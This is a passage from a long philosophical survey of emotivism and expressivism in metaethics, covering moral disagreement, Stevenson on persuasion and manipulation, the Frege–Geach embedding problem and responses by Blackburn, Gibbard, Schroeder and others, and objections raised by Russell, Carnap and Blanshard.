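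Realists can also appeal to disagreement in attitude. In 1991 Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet called Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use moral words to guide their conduct just as we do, although a different natural property governs their use of those words. Richard Boyd's realist theory implies that their word "wrong" would refer to something different from ours, so we wouldn't be disagreeing with them if we called an act "wrong" and they denied it. Horgan and Timmons thought it much more plausible that we would be. Björnsson reports that many cognitivists reply by accepting that the practical role of moral words explains the disagreement while denying that this role is part of what the words mean. Disagreement in attitude therefore answers Moore's objection to emotivism but doesn't support emotivism over these other views.

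### Whether people think one side must be incorrect

Philosophers on both sides of this debate have often assumed that when two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of them must be incorrect. Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary speakers think so. In their story, a man called Dylan buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a passer-by. Sam says Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim, who overhears, says he did. Some participants read that Sam came from their own culture, while others read about a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial in his place.

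In the first experiment, 248 people recruited online each answered one of two questions: whether at least one of the judgements must be incorrect, or whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the other's claim by saying "No". In the second, 521 people each answered either the question about incorrectness or a new one, whether the two speakers disagree. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), with 4 as the midpoint. The average answers were as follows.

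| Who denies that the stabbing was wrong | First experiment: "No" is appropriate | First experiment: one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree | Second experiment: one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the same culture | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| An extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

People were about as ready to see a disagreement with an extraterrestrial as with a fellow American, but much less ready to say that somebody must be incorrect when the disagreement was with an extraterrestrial. A third experiment, with 299 people, tested whether this was just an effect of asking about extraterrestrials. When an extraterrestrial said that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter, people gave an average rating of 5.6 for whether it was appropriate to answer "No" and 5.2 for whether one speaker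 must be incorrect, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the stabbing, the averages were 5.1 and 3.7.

Khoo and Knobe conclude that people recognise moral disagreements in which neither side has to be wrong. They suggest that speakers disagree when they make incompatible proposals about what everyone in the conversation should accept. If one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and another answers "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, though neither has said anything that could be false. This account is close to Stevenson's idea, but Khoo and Knobe apply it to moral claims that may well be true or false.

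The numbers give only modest support to the conclusion. The average for "one must be incorrect" fell below the midpoint only for extraterrestrials, and in the second experiment not even for them. The answers about two speakers from the same culture are also a problem for Ayer. If ordinary speakers thought of moral remarks as he did, they should have been just as reluctant to call anyone incorrect in that case, but on average they agreed that one of the two must be. Khoo and Knobe observe that some forms of relativism would predict a steady fall in this agreement as the cultures grow further apart.

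Moss and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that people's judgements about whether morality is objective signal how tolerant they are of disagreement. Another possible explanation, then, is that some participants declined to call the extraterrestrial incorrect because they wanted to seem open-minded about a very different form of life. The experiments are good evidence that people can see a disagreement without being sure that anyone is incorrect, which is all that Stevenson's reply to Moore requires. They are much weaker evidence about what moral sentences mean.

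### Reasons, persuasion and manipulation

If a moral dispute is a clash of attitudes, people resolve it by bringing their attitudes into agreement. They can do this by bribery or force, but Stevenson was interested in how they do it with words. He defined a reason as any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. If someone praises a man for his kindness to an elderly friend, we may point out that he is hoping to inherit the friend's money. If someone favours a tax bill, we may say that it will burden the poor and make little difference to the rich. Each statement gives the hearer a new belief, which affects her attitude through other attitudes she already has, such as a dislike of greed or a concern for the poor. The connection between the belief and the attitude is usually psychological, not logical. As Allan says, two people can agree on the relevant facts without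 either being logically compelled to accept the other's moral judgement.

Persuasion, in Stevenson's sense, changes attitudes without first changing beliefs. It works through the emotional force of words, metaphor, rhythm and tone of voice. Oya (2019), in *Classical Emotivism*, repeats Stevenson's example of a poor man and a rich man arguing about a public dole. They might agree about all its consequences and still disagree, because each is looking after his own interests. The poor man can then pour out his feelings, hoping the rich man will come to sympathise with people he had never cared about.

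Another method is the persuasive definition. Suppose someone says a friend lacks culture because he is badly educated and speaks ungrammatically. We answer that culture "in the true sense" is imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has in abundance. We have kept the word's praise but attached it to different qualities. Stevenson wrote that such words "are prizes" which each speaker tries to award to the qualities he prefers.

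Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that emotivism destroys any real distinction between manipulating people and dealing with them honestly. Following Kant, he held that we treat someone as an end when we offer her what we take to be good reasons and let her judge them, and as a means when we use whatever influence will work. He thought this contrast requires standards for good reasons that don't depend on anyone's preferences. If moral statements only express our feelings and influence other people's, there are no such standards, and every moral argument is an attempt to get others to feel as we do.

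Stevenson's distinction between reasons and persuasion doesn't answer the charge, because it doesn't separate honest influence from dishonest influence. A lie about a politician's finances counts as a reason on his definition if the liar expects it to change people's attitudes. Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream" counts as persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that much of what the cult leader Jim Jones did to get hundreds of followers to agree to suicide also counts as persuasion. Stevenson himself said that persuasion is sometimes good and sometimes bad.

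An emotivist can distinguish manipulation in another way, by how the influence works. Someone who lies, plays on a phobia or hides his purpose relies on the other person's not understanding what he is doing, while someone who states true facts, explains why they move her and is ready to change her own mind does not. This difference exists whether or not there are moral truths, and the emotivist can then condemn manipulation as she condemns anything else. Stevenson also denied that people who disagree in attitude must be rivals, since their discussion may be "an interchange of aims" from which both benefit.

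This reply answers the charge that emotivists can't tell manipulation from honest argument, but MacIntyre has another complaint. Suppose a campaigner truthfully and openly tells voters that a candidate's parents were immigrants, knowing that the voters dislike immigrants. By Stevenson's definition, he has given them a reason to vote against her. If we call it a bad reason, an emotivist will say that we are expressing disapproval of being influenced by such facts. MacIntyre wants a standard by which the reason would be bad even if nobody disapproved, and emotivism's theory of meaning doesn't include one. Whether this is a defect depends on whether such a standard exists, which is what cognitivists and emotivists disagree about.

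### When the facts run out

Critics have also complained that emotivism makes moral disputes impossible to resolve by reason. This is wrong about most disputes, since new beliefs often change people's attitudes. But Stevenson accepted that some disputes may have no rational solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Yale denied him tenure apparently because of this conclusion, which he had published during the Second World War. Blanshard thought that general acceptance of the theory would be "an international disaster". Even if he was right, that would not show the theory is false. Stevenson thought that people who cared about altruism would do better to argue for it, with moral words and clear reasons, than to look for support in an imaginary realm of values.

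Realists can't promise that every dispute has a rational solution either. They think there is a right answer, but people who reason well may not all accept it. How many moral disputes would survive full agreement on the facts is largely an empirical question. Tersman describes a dispute that might. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and traced this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. They suggested that many early settlers of the South came from herding societies, where a reputation for violence protected a man's cattle from thieves. John Doris and others argue that Southerners and Northerners might go on disagreeing about such violence even if they shared all the relevant facts. Critics answer that more careful reflection might still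 bring them together, and nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

The sincere endorser of murder already knows the facts and is consistent, so on Ayer's account there is nothing left to argue about. Stevenson would allow us a little more, because a fact someone already knows can affect her when she attends to it properly. A man who has known for years that smoking kills may quit after a friend's funeral. We could ask the endorser to spend an afternoon with a murdered man's children. She would learn nothing new about what murder does to families, but she might stop approving of it. Stevenson would call this persuasion if it changed her feelings without changing her beliefs. It needn't be manipulation, since we could tell her what we hoped for and she could refuse to come.

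She might also come, listen to the children and say again that murder is good. We would still disagree with her, because we couldn't accept her claim without giving up our own opposition to murder. But we would have no more arguments, and we would have to decide how to protect other people from her whether or not we thought she was mistaken.

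## Moral words inside negations, conditionals and arguments

Emotivists usually explain moral words with short statements such as "Stealing is wrong" or "Murder is good". But people also use moral words inside questions, denials and conditionals, such as "If murder is wrong, so is paying somebody to commit it." Philosophers call this embedding. Someone who says this conditional hasn't condemned anything. The sincere endorser of murder could say it herself, then argue that hiring an assassin isn't wrong, so murder isn't either. If "murder is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it is hard to see what the same words mean when the speaker isn't expressing any.

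Some philosophers credit Ross with raising this problem in 1939. John Searle and Peter Geach posed it independently in the 1960s, and most people now call it the Frege–Geach problem.

### Geach's argument about the cat

In *Assertion*, Geach (1965) credits Frege with the observation that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. "It is snowing" means the same when I say it to tell you about the weather as it does in "If it is snowing, the children will want to go out", which I can say without having looked out of the window. Geach thought that many philosophers forgot this when they explained a word by the act people perform with it. J. L. Austin, for example, held that a person who says "I know" is giving a guarantee, not describing himself. But nobody gives a guarantee by saying "If I know that this Vermeer is a forgery, and I'm no expert, it must be a clumsy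 one."

Geach's moral example is a piece of reasoning that a father might offer his son:

1. If it is bad to do something, it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat.

The father condemns tormenting the cat when he says that it is bad, but he condemns nothing when he states the "if" premise, since he can hardly be condemning "doing something". A boy who had never disapproved of anything could still accept that premise.

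An emotivist might answer that "bad" has a different meaning in an "if" clause. But then the argument would be invalid, like "Banks are beside rivers; my money is in a bank; so my money is beside a river." Geach's argument is plainly valid, so "bad" must mean the same each time it occurs, and he concludes that its meaning can't be the act of condemning. He accepts that the father condemns something, but thinks the father does so by asserting that the act is bad, much as someone can frighten people by asserting that the house is on fire.

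Searle's version allows a looser connection between words and acts. In *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008), Schroeder explains this connection by comparing "good" with "promise". Searle thought we understand "I promise to come" by knowing that people use it to promise. The connection survives in longer sentences, because "I don't promise to come" means I am not making that promise. But "This isn't good" does not mean "I am not commending this". I can decline to commend a film I haven't seen without denying that it is good.

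Stevenson could say that a moral word keeps its emotive disposition inside an "if" clause, even when nothing triggers it. But that doesn't explain why someone who accepts Geach's premises has to accept his conclusion.

### What a solution has to deliver

In a 1970 reply to Searle, Hare suggested that moral words behave under negation much as "green" does. "Green" means the same in "This is green" and "This is not green", and "not" reverses the circumstances in which the sentence is true. Similarly, "This is good" is suited to commending a thing, "This is not good" is suited to some other act, and the meaning of "not" supplies a fixed rule for getting from the first act to the second. Since "This is good" need only be *suited* to commending, it can keep its meaning when someone says it sarcastically or after "if".

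This shows how an emotivist could avoid Geach's charge of equivocation, but Hare didn't work out the rules. Schroeder points out that not every rule would work. If "not" turned every moral sentence into a promise to get married before July, the rule would be fixed, but it wouldn't explain why "This is good" and "This is not good" contradict each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what a satisfactory account of moral language must do. It must build the meaning of a long sentence from the meanings of its parts, because people understand moral sentences they have never heard before. It must keep valid arguments valid and contradictions contradictory. It must also assign each sentence an attitude that people who accept the sentence could plausibly have. Minimalism about truth, on which calling a sentence true does no more than affirm it, explains "It is true that murder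 is wrong", but without further help it doesn't explain what "murder is wrong" means after "if". The full task is enormous, since people also hope, fear and wonder whether things are good, but most of the work so far has concerned "if" and "not".

### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

Blackburn proposed in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that a moral "if" sentence expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. On this account, "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" expresses approval of letting disapproval of getting him to lie follow from disapproval of lying. People do seem to have such attitudes. We think badly of a man who condemns lying and then sends his brother to lie for him. Someone can also have this attitude without disapproving of lying, as Geach's example requires.

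Suppose a woman accepts the "if" sentence and disapproves of lying, but doesn't disapprove of getting her brother to lie. She then has a combination of attitudes that she herself disapproves of. Blackburn says she has a "fractured sensibility", and uses this to explain why she ought to accept the conclusion or give up a premise. The proposal is part of his quasi-realism, which aims to show that an expressivist may speak of moral truth, error and objectivity. He thinks that if our habits of moral reasoning make sense as ways of organising attitudes, we are entitled to keep them.

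Many critics have replied that the woman's fault is the wrong sort. She falls short of a standard she approves of, but so does a man who thinks adultery wrong and commits it. He may be weak or hypocritical, but he hasn't contradicted himself. A person does contradict herself if she accepts that it is snowing, and that if it is snowing it is cold, but denies that it is cold. Moral arguments seem to be valid in the same way.

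Mark van Roojen made the objection more precise in 1996. Schroeder presents it using a version of Blackburn's theory on which "If stealing is wrong, murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of disapproving of stealing without also disapproving of murder. On this version, "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing without disapproving of murder" expresses exactly the same attitude. So if Blackburn has explained why the "if" sentence and "Stealing is wrong" together imply that murder is wrong, he has also shown that this second sentence and "Stealing is wrong" imply it, which they don't. Suppose a tyrant will kill a hostage unless everybody who disapproves of stealing also disapproves of whistling. It might then be wrong to disapprove of stealing without disapproving of whistling, but it wouldn't follow that whistling is wrong.

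Expressivists can fairly answer that logic also applies to sentences that don't state facts. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" seem to lead to "Take an umbrella", though a command is neither true nor false. Hare relied on such examples, and Charlow (2013), in *The problem with the Frege–Geach problem*, uses the semantics of imperatives to argue that some version of expressivism escapes the problem. A logic of commands would show that Blackburn's goal is possible, but not that disapproval of one's own attitudes is the way to reach it. Van Roojen's example suggests that expressivists need attitudes that conflict as contradictory beliefs do, and intentions may be like this. Someone who intends to spend all of tomorrow in Paris and all of it in Rome has made a mistake very like believing that she will do both.

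### Too few places for "not"

To account for disagreement, emotivists already had to explain why nobody can consistently accept both "Murder is good" and "Murder is not good". Since the mid-1990s philosophers have worked mainly on this problem, because negation is simpler than "if". Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 that even negation is surprisingly difficult to explain, because there are three places to put a "not" in "Jon thinks that murder is wrong" but only two in "Jon disapproves of murder".

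| What Jon thinks | What Jon's attitude is |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murder is wrong | Jon disapproves of murder |
| Jon does not think that murder is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murder |
| Jon thinks that murder is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering |

A baby does not think that murder is wrong, because it has no opinion on the subject. If Jon thinks that murder is not wrong, he believes that it is permissible. If he thinks that not murdering is wrong, he believes in something like a duty to murder. An expressivist has to distinguish these three cases, but she lacks an account of the second, which she needs to explain what "Murder is not wrong" means.

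Calling something "not wrong" doesn't have to express approval of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* points out that approving of a thing presumably goes with thinking it right or good, not merely thinking it not wrong. Most of us think that wearing odd socks is not wrong, without feeling any approval of it. The sincere endorser, who says that murder is good, therefore claims more than someone who says only that it isn't wrong.

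Schroeder (2008) proves in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* that "Murder is not wrong" can't express disapproval of something other than murder, at least if disapproval conflicts with itself only when a person directs it at incompatible things. If the sentence expressed disapproval of some *x*, then *x* would have to be incompatible with murdering, because "Murder is not wrong" contradicts "Murder is wrong". By the same reasoning, "Not murdering is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of some *y* that is incompatible with not murdering. Anyone who did *x* would not be murdering, and anyone who did *y* would be murdering, so nobody could do both. The two sentences would then express disapproval of incompatible things and contradict each other. But they don't contradict each other, since somebody who thinks that murder is optional accepts both.

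Most expressivists have therefore introduced a separate attitude, often called tolerance. This fills the gap in the table, but Schroeder objects that it leaves the contradiction unexplained. People can disapprove of their neighbours' drumming and still tolerate it. The expressivist needs a special kind of tolerance that nobody can consistently combine with disapproval, and she can't simply assume it exists. Geach had noticed a related difference between attitudes and beliefs. Love and hate are opposite attitudes that people can have towards the same thing, but belief has no opposite of this kind. Christians and Muslims may call each other unbelievers, but both groups have beliefs, and they disagree because the contents of those beliefs conflict.

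It is also unclear whether "murder is not wrong" expresses tolerance of murder. Mackie's error theory seems to commit him to saying this, but he need not have been more tolerant of murder than anyone else. An expressivist can reply that he was making a claim about what exists, not giving a moral opinion. She then has to explain how his claim differs from the moral opinion that murder is permissible, since he could have used the same words for both.

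Expressivists need other new attitudes besides tolerance. "Murder is wrong and stealing is wrong" requires one, since thinking this is different from disapproving of the combined act of murdering and stealing. The denial of that sentence requires another, and so on without end. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accepted this in 2006 and gave each complex moral sentence its own kind of mental state, which they identified by the other states it conflicts with. Schroeder complains that they have listed what an expressivist must explain without explaining it. "Grass is green", "Grass is not green" and "Grass is green or snow is white" all express the same attitude, belief, and it would be odd if moral sentences required infinitely many.

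### Gibbard's worlds and plans

Gibbard's solution represents facts and plans together. A possible world is a complete way that things might be. Gibbard pairs each possible world with each complete set of norms, which settles whether every act is forbidden, permitted or required. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) he used norms, and in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) he replaced them with plans. A judgement excludes some of these pairs and keeps the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, he can then define the logical words by what they do to the pairs:

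- "And" keeps the pairs that both of its parts keep.
- "Or" keeps the pairs that at least one part keeps.
- "Not" keeps the pairs that the original sentence excludes.
- "If" excludes a pair only when the "if" clause keeps it and the main clause excludes it.

An argument is valid if no pair survives the premises together with the denial of the conclusion.

Geach's argument can serve as a small example. We leave the facts aside for now and plan for only two acts, tormenting the cat and getting your brother to torment it. Each act can be forbidden or permitted, so there are four possible plans.

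| Plan | "Tormenting the cat is bad" | "If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your brother to do it is bad" | "Getting your brother to do it is bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids both | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Forbids only tormenting the cat | Keeps | Excludes | Excludes |
| Forbids only getting your brother to do it | Excludes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Permits both | Excludes | Keeps | Excludes |

The two premises rule out every plan except the one that forbids both acts, and the conclusion is consistent with that plan, so the argument is valid. The "if" sentence is also consistent with the plan that permits both acts, so someone can accept it without disapproving of anything. To include facts, we pair each plan with a way the world might be. "If cats feel pain, tormenting them is bad" rules out only the pairs in which cats feel pain and the plan permits tormenting them. Once we learn that cats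 do feel pain, every remaining pair has a plan that forbids tormenting them.

The method does what Geach asked for, but negation still causes difficulty. In his 2003 book Gibbard imagines ideal planners who have made up their minds about everything. Schroeder objects that these planners always decide either to do an act or not to do it, so any planner who doesn't reject murder plans to commit it. The same planners then accept "Murder is not wrong" and "Not murdering is wrong", which gives the two sentences the same meaning. The worked case avoids this by letting a plan permit an act without requiring it. James Dreier proposed a similar repair in 2006 that lets ideal planners be indifferent between options but not undecided. A diner who doesn't mind whether she has soup or salad has settled the question, but one who is still reading the menu is undecided. To use the distinction, an expressivist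 must explain it without saying that the first diner *believes* neither dish is better.

Schroeder's deeper complaint is that the sets show which thoughts conflict, but not what the thought that murder isn't wrong consists in, or why it conflicts with disapproval. A realist could use the same sets to represent beliefs about moral facts, so nothing in the logic is specially expressivist. This is right, but Gibbard has a better answer than someone who merely stipulates a state of tolerance. Anyone who makes plans knows that she can't both rule an option out and leave it open, and it isn't obvious that this needs a deeper explanation. However, thinking murder permissible may not be the same as leaving it open in one's plans. Someone might have firmly ruled out ever working as a butcher and still think there is nothing wrong with it, so the plans would have to be specifically moral.

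### Schroeder's attitude of being for

Schroeder thinks expressivists can solve the negation problem only by dividing disapproval into parts. Suppose a philosopher held that "Grass is green" expresses a simple attitude towards grass called "believing-green". He could explain "Grass is not green" only by inventing a second attitude, "believing-not-green", and he couldn't say why the two conflict. We avoid this trouble because believing-green consists of a general attitude, belief, and a property, being green, so "not" can go between them.

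Moral judgements could have a similar structure. Schroeder's general attitude is "being for" something, and he illustrates it by treating disapproval of murder as being for blaming people for murder. If Jon thinks that murder is not wrong, he is for *not blaming* people for murder. This differs from not being for blaming them, and from being for blaming people who don't murder. The account fills every entry in Unwin's table and explains the contradiction, because nobody can both blame people for murder and not blame them for it.

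The rules for other logical words follow the same pattern, and they show that Geach's argument is valid. The father is for blaming people who torment the cat. He also accepts the "if" sentence, so he is for either not blaming them or blaming people who get their brothers to do it. If he denied the conclusion, he would be for not blaming people who get their brothers to do it. He can't do all three, so accepting the premises and denying the conclusion is inconsistent.

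For this to work, it must be inconsistent to be for incompatible things. Intending incompatible things is inconsistent, but desiring them apparently isn't, since a dieter can want to eat a cake and want not to eat it without contradicting herself. Being for something must therefore be more like intending it than like the approval and disapproval that Ayer and Stevenson described. Some philosophers explain the inconsistency of intentions by saying that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If they are right, expressivists lose their best example of an attitude that conflicts as beliefs do without depending on belief. Schroeder thinks that Michael Bratman has given powerful arguments against this explanation.

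A greater difficulty comes from sentences that combine moral and factual claims, such as "Murder is wrong and grass is green." Schroeder wants to explain every contradiction by one attitude, so he has to treat ordinary beliefs as cases of being for something too. In *Being For* (2008) he suggests that believing that grass is green is being for proceeding as if grass is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is ironic, because non-cognitivists began by contrasting moral judgements with beliefs, and here an expressivist explains belief itself as a practical attitude.

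The new account then has too many places for "not". Being for *not proceeding as if* grass is green is different from being for *proceeding as if grass is not green*. Someone who doesn't know what colour grass is might be for the first but not the second. Schroeder therefore assigns each sentence a pair of attitudes, one stronger than the other, but the two are identical for moral sentences. Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021), explain why this causes a problem with "might". On the account Schroeder considers, "might" replaces the stronger attitude with the weaker one. Since the two are identical for moral sentences, "Murder might be wrong" means the same as "Murder is wrong".

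Schroeder acknowledged the difficulty, and by the end of his book he doubted that the approach could handle tense, "might" and words like "every". He thought this counted against expressivism, but others, including Horgan and Timmons, saw it as a reason to stop insisting on a single attitude.

### Theories that combine belief and attitude

Copp's comparison of moral words with "cur" suggests another approach, because insults fit easily into longer sentences. "If that dog is a cur, keep it away from the sheep" makes sense, and arguments that contain the word can be valid. Theories that combine belief and attitude use the descriptive part of a moral sentence to explain its logical relations to other sentences.

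On Michael Ridge's version, what a speaker describes depends on her own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this kind of theory with a speaker who disapproves of all and only sour things. When she calls something wrong, she expresses her disapproval and describes it as sour. "If lying is wrong, he will lie" then has the same factual content for her as "If lying is sour, he will lie", and ordinary logic applies. But her attitudes could change between a premise and the conclusion, and then "wrong" would describe a different property and she would be equivocating after all. Her hearers would also have to know a good deal about her attitudes to know what she was telling them. Ridge and others have replied to these objections.

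Copp and Daniel Boisvert hold that a moral word, like an insult, describes the same property whoever uses it, so a change of attitude can't cause equivocation. They still have to explain why accepting the premises of a valid argument commits a person to the *attitude* that the conclusion expresses. If the father's conclusion expresses disapproval of getting one's brother to torment the cat, disapproval of tormenting the cat isn't enough to support it. Boisvert answers that a moral word expresses the same general attitude wherever it occurs. "Bad" might always express disapproval of anything with a certain property, even after "if", so the premises would already express the attitude that the conclusion expresses.

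This works less well for reports of what people think. When we say that Sarah thinks cursing is wrong, we hope to explain why she doesn't curse, so we need to attribute disapproval to her. But if I say that Sarah thinks your dog is a cur, I express my own contempt, not Sarah's. The comparison with insults therefore fails for the reports we use to explain moral motivation. Incurvati and Schlöder add that these theories don't properly explain how the two parts of a moral judgement are connected.

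It also follows that someone who sincerely endorses murder states something that may be false. On Copp's theory, she attributes to murder a property it may not have. Ridge's version leaves her less room for error, because her own attitudes help to determine what she is describing. Both theories solve the embedding problem by giving up Ayer's claim that the moral part of her remark states nothing. Stevenson would have found this easier to accept than Ayer would, because he allowed moral words some descriptive meaning.

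### Rejection as a basic act

Incurvati and Schlöder begin with the word "not". Frege showed that its meaning can't be that the speaker is denying something. In an example from *The Frege Geach Problem*, a speaker who says "If the cat is not on Matt, then he won't get hives" doesn't deny that the cat is on Matt. Timothy Smiley pointed out in 1996 that people can also deny something by asking a question and answering it: "Is the cat on Matt? No!" This "No!" can't go inside an "if" clause, so Frege's argument doesn't affect it.

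Incurvati and Schlöder follow Smiley in treating assent and dissent as basic attitudes, and they assume that assenting to a claim and dissenting from it is inconsistent. They explain "not" by the inferences that connect it with these attitudes. Someone who assents to "The cat is not on Matt", for instance, is committed to dissenting from "The cat is on Matt". They explain "wrong" similarly. Anyone who assents to "Murder is wrong" is committed to disapproving of murder, and anyone who disapproves of murder is committed to assenting to "Murder is wrong". Since "wrong" doesn't express disapproval directly, it can occur after "if" or "not" when nobody disapproves of anything.

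They distinguish two kinds of dissent to explain what "Murder is not wrong" expresses. Suppose Alice says that X or Y will win an election, and Bob answers, "No, X or Y or Z will win." Bob dissents from Alice's claim without claiming that X and Y will both lose. If Z then drops out, he can accept what Alice said without having changed his mind, so his dissent was unstable. Saying that murder *might* not be wrong expresses this unstable kind of dissent from "Murder is wrong", while saying that murder is not wrong expresses stable dissent, which a person can give up only by changing her mind. This distinction fills the gap in Unwin's table without a special attitude of tolerance. It also distinguishes "Murder is wrong" from "Murder might be wrong", which Schroeder's account failed to do.

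Schroeder would ask why assent and dissent conflict. Incurvati and Schlöder answer that every theory has to take some inconsistency as basic. Schroeder himself assumes that it is inconsistent to believe contradictory things, but not to wonder about them. We can also observe people treating "Yes" and "No" as conflicting answers in conversation. Pérez Carballo goes further in *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, arguing that if negation is a problem, it is a problem for most of us, not just expressivists. He doubts that facts about what would make our beliefs true can explain the basic inferences we draw between them. If he is right, cognitivists can't claim an explanation of negation that expressivists lack.

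Incurvati and Schlöder's theory handles "not" better than its rivals, but in other respects it gives the emotivist less than she wants. They say it is compatible with the existence of moral facts, so it doesn't support the claim that moral sentences state no such facts. It also loosens the link between moral judgement and motivation, because a person can be committed to disapproving of something without disapproving of it, just as she can be committed to a conclusion she hasn't drawn. On this theory, Patrick, who agreed that he was obliged to help and didn't care, made a real moral judgement but failed to form the attitude it committed him to. Many people will think this describes him correctly, but an emotivist who agrees can no longer say that making the judgement consists in having the attitude.

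### Wishful thinking

Even if expressivists find a theory that makes all the right arguments valid, they face an objection that Cian Dorr raised in 2002. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman accepts that if an act is wrong, George will do it. She has never seen anything wrong with hitting Sam, but now she comes to think it is wrong. It seems reasonable for her to infer that George will hit Sam. But if expressivism is true, all that has changed is that she now disapproves of hitting Sam, and she has formed a belief about what George will do on that basis. This looks like wishful thinking, as if she had decided that tomorrow would be sunny because she had started to want a picnic.

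Gibbard's pairs show that the problem remains even if the embedding problem is solved. Her view of George excludes every pair in which the plan forbids hitting Sam and George doesn't hit him. Her new disapproval excludes every pair in which the plan permits hitting Sam. In the remaining pairs, George hits Sam. The logic is correct, which is troubling because she seems to have learned something about George without any new evidence. A cognitivist can say that she discovered a fact about hitting Sam and combined it with what she already knew about George.

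David Enoch gave an early reply to Dorr in 2003, which Schroeder later criticised. Lenman, Budolfson and Mabrito have all supported the idea that an expressivist who solves the embedding problem needs no separate answer to Dorr. On this view, explaining why the argument is valid also explains why it can be reasonable to accept its conclusion.

Van Roojen answered in 2019 that validity isn't enough. The woman can't consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion, but she could either conclude that George will hit Sam or decide that George doesn't do *everything* that is wrong. The reasonable choice depends on her evidence. If she formed her view of George by watching him humiliate people, and she now disapproves of hitting Sam because she has realised that it would humiliate him, she has evidence that George will do it, and an expressivist can say so. But if an eloquent friend changed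 her feelings about hitting Sam without telling her anything new, she has no more reason than before to expect George to hit him, and she ought to doubt her generalisation about George.

This is a sensible way to treat the two cases. A cognitivist should agree that an eloquent friend may leave someone with an unjustified moral belief, which is a poor basis for predictions. The cognitivist can add that the moral belief is justified when the person has good evidence that hitting Sam is wrong. An expressivist must instead explain how evidence can support disapproval well enough for a person to rely on it in forming beliefs about George. Van Roojen suggests that such an explanation may conflict with the Humean arguments for non-cognitivism. Those arguments depend on a contrast between belief and desire, and an expressivist who says that evidence can justify disapproval, much as it justifies a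 belief, has given up part of that contrast.

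## The charge that a sincere endorsement of cruelty cannot be mistaken

Suppose expressivists do find a logic that makes moral arguments valid. The sincere endorser of murder could then validly argue that whatever rewards boldness is good, that murder rewards boldness, and that murder is therefore good. An early emotivist would find nothing false in her moral premise or her conclusion. Many critics have thought this refutes emotivism, and it troubled at least one emotivist.

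The logician Bertrand Russell published his version of emotivism in *Religion and Science* (1935), a year before Ayer's book. *Russell's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he took "X is good" to express a wish, "Would that everyone desired X!", which, like "Oh to be in England!", is neither true nor false. This was his main view for the rest of his life, but he never liked it. He wrote that he couldn't see how to refute the arguments for it, yet couldn't believe that "all that is wrong with wanton cruelty is that I don't like it".

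Taken literally, this remark misdescribes his theory. "Cruelty is wrong because I dislike it" is itself a moral claim, and an odd one, since it suggests that cruelty would be fine if Russell came to enjoy it. An emotivist can reject that claim as firmly as anyone. He can oppose the victims' suffering whatever he or anyone else might come to enjoy.

Russell also put the worry in a way that is harder to answer. He said that if somebody proposed to introduce bullfighting into America, he would oppose it and would feel that his desires in the matter "are right, whatever that may mean". Charles Pigden, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, counts this feeling as evidence against the theory. "Oh to be in England!" just expresses a wish, and nobody who understands it could feel that it was true. So if Russell could coherently feel that "Bullfighting is bad" was true, that sentence probably doesn't just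 express a wish. This is some evidence, but not strong evidence, because the grammar of "Bullfighting is bad" might create an illusion, much as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, thought that "Killing is evil" looks like an assertion but only expresses a wish. In a 1935 passage that Price quotes in *From Non-cognitivism to Global Expressivism*, he says that this grammatical form has deceived most philosophers into trying to disprove their opponents' value statements, which "can neither be proved nor disproved". On his view, a value statement asserts nothing, so nobody can make a mistake by asserting a false one.

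Damböck (2024), in *Carnap's Noncognitivism*, quotes Carnap's later claim that two people could share all their beliefs, reason perfectly, and still differ in attitude. One could sincerely endorse murder while the other opposed it. Carnap claimed only that this was logically possible, and in 1964 he wrote sympathetically of a friend's hope that humanity would gradually come to share one system of values. But such agreement would be a fact about what people had come to want, and it wouldn't show that the last person to disagree was mistaken.

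### The unseen rabbit and the Roman spectators

In *The New Subjectivism in Ethics* (1949), Blanshard used the rabbit that dies in a trap to make a further objection. He argued that if "bad" only expresses the feeling of whoever finds the rabbit, then its suffering wasn't bad at the time, and if nobody ever finds it, nothing bad ever happened. Most people would find this absurd.

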